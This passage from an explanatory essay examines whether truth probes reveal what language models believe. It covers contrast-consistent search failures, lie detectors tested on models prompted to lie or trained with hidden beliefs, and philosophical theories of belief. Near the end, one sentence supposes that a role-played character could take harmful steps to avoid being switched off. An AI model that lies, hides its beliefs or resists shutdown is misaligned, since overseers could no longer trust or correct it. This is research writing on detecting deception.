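Contrast-consistent search seemed to avoid the problem of labels. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a model are likely to share. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no property of the questions can satisfy these conditions perfectly. Let $h(q)$ be 1 or 0 for each question $q$ according to any rule, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Now take a probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The two terms of the loss become

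$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\big]^2 = 0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0$$

The loss is as low as it can be, and the probe's score for "Yes" is $h(q)$. A probe for truth has no lower loss than a probe for the number of letters.

A second theorem shows that any existing probe can be altered to give any chosen set of answers without changing the loss. Subtracting both of the probe's outputs from 1 reverses an unwanted answer, so outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The pairs add up to 1.1 and 0.9, so the consistency term stays at 0.01. Under the original formula, the confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because that formula favours low outputs. Farquhar and colleagues therefore proved the theorem for a corrected formula that treats high and low outputs alike.

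The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them. A linear probe may well be unable to count letters, for example. The property a probe finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training method, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

Researchers asked the language model Chinchilla-70B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Contrast-consistent search then classified the reviews with 50% accuracy. In many of 50 runs with different random starting weights, the probe identified the added word perfectly. Two standard methods for finding groups in data, which ignore the consistency conditions, also found the added word. The hidden states still contained the reviews' sentiment, but less prominently.

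In a subtler experiment, the prompt showed a character, Alice, sorting texts by topic. She answered correctly except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues caution that they don't know whether any of their probes tracked Alice's beliefs. In another version, where the prompt stated her opinion, a probe could have succeeded by checking whether two words matched.

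Adding more consistency conditions would not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that, for any property $P$, the probability that a statement is true and has $P$ and the probability that it is false or lacks $P$ must add up to 1. The beliefs of a consistent character can also satisfy every law of logic. Burns suggested that a model contains only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because predicting text from the internet requires tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

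Ordinary logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments. So labels help a probe ignore distractions like "Banana", but they bring back the problem that the probe may track a property that always accompanies truth rather than truth itself.

### Whether the direction kept its meaning

The statements people most want to check usually differ from those a probe was fitted on. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested what happens when the source of the lie changes. In one set of tests, prompts gave 31 models various reasons to lie. In another, Cooney used 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, and verified these by reading the models' written reasoning and checking that the beliefs carried over to new tasks.

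Four lie detectors did better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie. On the specially trained models, the two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities did much worse. A language model that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

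Limiting the claim to conditions where control statements still score correctly helps, but the statement in question may behave differently from the controls, as the chakra questions did. Suppose a probe is right 95% of the time within its range and 50% of the time outside it, and a statement has an even chance of falling within that range. The reading then has a 72.5% chance of being right, however extreme the score is.

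### Whether the model uses it

A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on the output. Researchers can test for an effect by intervening on the hidden state, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give an example of a good intervention in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. In their example, a user is about to go out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the model's hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" along the probe direction towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the direction to reason about umbrellas.

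Their example is hypothetical, but it is a better test than asking the model to label the statement TRUE or FALSE after a push. The push might directly favour one of those two words, whereas "newspaper" makes sense only as a consequence of the changed belief.

To interpret such a test, researchers need some idea of the model's goal. An honest adviser and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they would recommend different things. This is why the reversed steering after the chakras conversation was hard to interpret. Grammar is easier to test because the expected result doesn't depend on the model's goal. If researchers change the stored form of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is".

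### Whether a used state is a belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines belief, roughly, as the attitude of taking something to be the case. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes the easiest argument that models have beliefs: they can name the capital of France, so they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. But a system can carry information without believing anything, as an encyclopaedia does. Even in minds that have beliefs, some representations are not beliefs.

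A model could use a supposition without believing it. For example, a model writing dialogue for a flat-earther may use "the Earth is flat" to work out what the character would say about ships on the horizon. Pushing the hidden state for that claim towards "false" could change the dialogue, and the state would then pass a test of use even if the model does not take the Earth to be flat.

One way to distinguish a supposition from a belief is to change the task. A supposition made for a story should stop guiding the model when the story ends, but a belief should also affect its answers in other tasks, such as travel advice and physics homework. This is a test of lasting influence on behaviour, which doesn't require the probe direction to stay fixed.

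Murray Shanahan, who also worked on the conversation experiments, raised a more basic objection in 2022. He argued that a bare language model only predicts which words will follow others, so it doesn't make judgements at all. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit but still need accurate beliefs about companies. Azaria and Mitchell suggested that a model tracks the truth as a means of predicting words, but whether it does is an empirical question.

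### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees. The more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call the representation belief-like.

| Standard | Requirement | What can happen if the axis is unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer | A frozen probe fails, though a refitted one may pass |
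| Coherence | Readings roughly obey logic and don't change when a sentence is reworded | A statement and its negation can both score high |
| Uniformity | The same decoding rule works across subjects | The rule fails when the direction turns or flips |
| Use | The model relies on the representation as it would on a belief | The same push can have opposite effects |

The accuracy standard reflects the idea that true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein choose truth over reasonableness because it is easier to test, and they apply the standard only to settled questions. Requiring only reasonable beliefs might seem fairer, since developers could train a model on convincing falsehoods.

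An unstable axis most directly threatens uniformity. If the direction for "true" flips between subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein count this as a different decoding rule, even though both directions lie along the same line. But they call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because it is meant to help researchers find beliefs. If researchers discovered when the direction flips, they could write a single, more complex rule that covers both cases. The equation with separate directions for truth and association does something similar for negated statements.

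A probe that reads truth and falsehood backwards can still pass a coherence test that uses only negation. It scores "Paris is in France" as false and "Paris is not in France" as true, which is consistent. But it also scores the false sentence "Paris is in France and Oslo is in Sweden" as true, even though it scores the first half as false. Sentences with "and" can therefore expose an inverted probe without any truth labels, provided that the readings were coherent before the inversion.

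The four standards apply at a single moment, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. They hesitate to require stability while training changes a model's weights, but think some stability within a conversation may be reasonable to require. A model could therefore meet all four standards along one direction before a conversation and along a different direction after it. Each reading would be belief-like in its own context, but subtracting one score from the other would be meaningless without a way to convert between them.

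### A flipped score, if beliefs are stored representations

Suppose a probe's score for "I have experiences" is −2 at the start of a conversation about consciousness and 2 after twenty messages, while its scores for settled scientific facts stay the same. Lampinen and colleagues saw similar flips for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences). We can't use accuracy to decide which reading is right, because there is no agreed answer. Whether the model's belief has changed depends partly on what a belief is.

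Representational theories hold that believing something means having an internal representation of it that plays the right role. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept some version of this view. The most demanding versions require each belief to have its own lasting physical state that carries its content.

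Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks have no separate internal states that carry individual beliefs. Common sense treats beliefs as separate items. For example, someone can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A detective who knows that a hotel is closed and that a train is out of service may use only one of these facts to work out that the butler is lying.

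Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. It also correctly judged that cats have legs and don't have scales, though neither proposition about cats was in its training data. Each weight helped store many propositions. The researchers then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no separate part of it stored the new proposition. They concluded that if human memory works this way, beliefs as common sense understands them don't exist, but they didn't argue that it does.

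Some critics suggested that a belief is the pattern of activity in the network's hidden units, which for "Dogs have fur" was (21, 75, 73, 12). A truth probe reads the same kind of pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Others suggested that a belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that these dispositions aren't separate enough for one to be active while another is not. They conceded that finding separate encodings hidden in the network would seriously undermine their argument.

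On a representational theory, the flipped score is weak evidence of a changed belief. The model's weights don't change during the conversation, so neither does anything they store about the model's experiences. The flip could reflect a passing judgement, or a new representation in the hidden states of earlier messages, which later tokens can still attend to. To show that the model had acquired a belief, researchers would need to find a state that represents this particular claim, lasts for several messages and affects relevant inferences. The truth axis can't be that state because all statements share it.

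### A flipped score, if beliefs are patterns of conduct

Interpretationist theories attribute beliefs and desires to a system based on its behaviour. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, on this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. The best-known version, Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, treats a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so predicts its behaviour.

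Dispositional theories are similar, but they identify a belief with a set of tendencies to act and react. Schwitzgebel holds that beliefs depend on stable patterns in behaviour and related dispositions rather than on the system's architecture. On both views, the axis could turn by 90° without affecting the belief if the conduct stayed the same, and even a perfectly stable axis would not be enough for belief if the conduct made no sense.

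Recent experiments give some support to describing models this way. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models, unlike early ones, are coherent enough for a hidden belief state to predict their behaviour well. The tests used one-off decisions, and the paper acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that the models have beliefs. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) makes the weaker claim that priorities inferred from models' choices in simple decision problems resemble beliefs, but only within that kind of decision.

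An interpretationist would judge the flipped score by what else changed. Suppose the user asks the model to list everyone who could suffer during a long experiment in which the model will take part. If the model left itself off the list before the conversation but now includes itself, and it makes similar changes in other tasks, this supports a change of belief. If it only says "I have experiences" when the subject comes up, the change is probably confined to how it talks. The belief could also be real but temporary, because a new conversation would start without it.

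Some dispositionalists hold that belief also requires dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised. *AI Wellbeing* calls these theories "wide". In our example, a wide theory implies that a system incapable of experience could not fully believe "I have experiences", because it would lack some of the required dispositions. Any model that did fully believe it would therefore be right. We can't tell from the probe score whether the model has these dispositions.

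Interpretationist theories can also attribute beliefs to too many things. Some versions imply that a thermometer has beliefs, because we can explain its behaviour as an attempt to report the temperature. *AI Wellbeing* distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable in this way is enough for having beliefs, from supplemented versions that add background conditions. A supplemented theory could require some internal organisation, and probes might then be relevant again to whether a model has beliefs.

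### A flipped score, if the belief belongs to a character

Shanahan and two colleagues argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that it is inappropriate to ascribe beliefs to a dialogue agent itself. A simulacrum (a character the model generates) can appear to have beliefs to the extent that the model plays it convincingly. On this account, the flipped score could mean that the model is now playing a character who claims to have experiences, and we would not have to conclude that the model has changed its mind.

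The character may not be fixed when the conversation begins. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan describes a model as maintaining many possible characters at once. The opening messages may fit both an assistant that denies having experiences and one that is open to the idea, and later messages may rule out the one that denies them. The score would then change because fewer characters remained likely.

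The two-sided argument about consciousness supports this account, since the scores reversed each time the speaker changed. But the account makes it harder to say which reading is correct. In the role-play tests by von Klinski and colleagues, many of the eight existing probes failed to separate true answers from false ones, but a probe trained on better data followed the facts. A model may therefore represent both the facts and the character's view, and the "belief" a researcher finds may depend partly on how they fitted the probe.

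Shanahan does not rule out genuine belief in future systems. His main objection to crediting simple chatbots with belief is that they can't check what they say against the outside world and correct it. Systems with cameras, search tools and persistent memory could do more of this. He and his colleagues also admit that the line between playing an agent and being one becomes less clear when the system can send emails. A character that believes it has experiences could take harmful steps to avoid being switched off, whether or not the underlying model believes anything.

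### An unstable axis does not rule out belief

Conversely, a shifting truth axis doesn't rule out beliefs on any of the three accounts. Interpretationists and dispositionalists don't require a fixed axis. The role-play account denies that simple chatbots have beliefs of their own, but for other reasons. Representationalists require a lasting vehicle, but the vehicle can last while the code researchers use to read it changes.

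Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to using a brain scan to tell whether someone believes a claim. If a decoder trained on one person's scans in January stopped working in June, we would ask the person questions, watch what they did and recalibrate the decoder, rather than conclude that they had lost all their beliefs.

A change in a probe's score can even count in favour of belief. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that implies that a model has beliefs only if it can revise them in response to strong counter-evidence. A deployed model might meet this condition by learning from the text of a conversation, even though its weights are normally fixed. It might then have occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment, even if it lacks dispositional beliefs, which people keep while thinking of other things. On this view, a score that good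 evidence could never change would be more worrying than one that sometimes changes. But a score that flips after pure flattery or a change of speaker is not responding to evidence.

Herrmann and Levinstein draw a more modest conclusion from instability: a model that tracks truth piecemeal still has beliefs in some sense, but it has no single belief-like representation. They think attributing beliefs would be much less helpful if no representation met their standards. That is a claim about usefulness, and better methods could change it.

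Other findings would be stronger evidence against belief, such as the model giving contradictory answers when a question is reworded in ordinary ways, or making decisions that don't reflect what it has just asserted. If refitted probes, including nonlinear ones, failed, that would be evidence against a readable representation at the layers tested, though the model's behavior might still show a belief.

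### How to word a claim

The table gives wording that fits four kinds of evidence about "I have experiences" in our example.

| Evidence | What one may say | What this doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| A single reading | "A probe fitted on factual statements gives this statement a score of 2." | That the score has its usual meaning here |
| A reading with controls | "The statement now scores like settled truths, which the probe still separates from falsehoods. Irrelevant text doesn't produce this shift." | That the model uses the direction, or whose view it reflects |
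| A refitted probe | "Hidden states in this conversation still distinguish the labelled truths from the labelled falsehoods." | That the old direction survived, or that the new one measures the same property |
| A tested intervention | "Pushing this hidden state towards 'false' changes answers that depend on the statement. Random pushes of the same size don't." | That the effect would occur in another context, or that the state is a belief and not a supposition |

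Controls, refitted probes and interventions cannot be ranked in a single order of strength. A refitted probe provides less evidence about the original reading than good controls do, because refitting tests something different. An intervention shows that changing activations along the direction has an effect, but without controls, we may not know what the direction represents. A claim about belief should also specify the layer, the prompt format and the statements used for fitting.

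A researcher who writes that a model "believes" something should define the word, so that readers can replace it with specific measurements and check each one. Sturgeon and colleagues use it as shorthand for a combination of probe scores, how often a model defends a claim when challenged, and whether it later reasons from the claim. They say they aren't claiming the model literally holds beliefs, and that their probes may track a related property, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

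In our example, interventions and behavioural tests together could support the claim that, in this conversation, the model answers and reasons as though it had experiences. To claim that the model believes it has experiences, we would also need a theory of belief and a reason to attribute the belief to the model rather than to a character it is playing.
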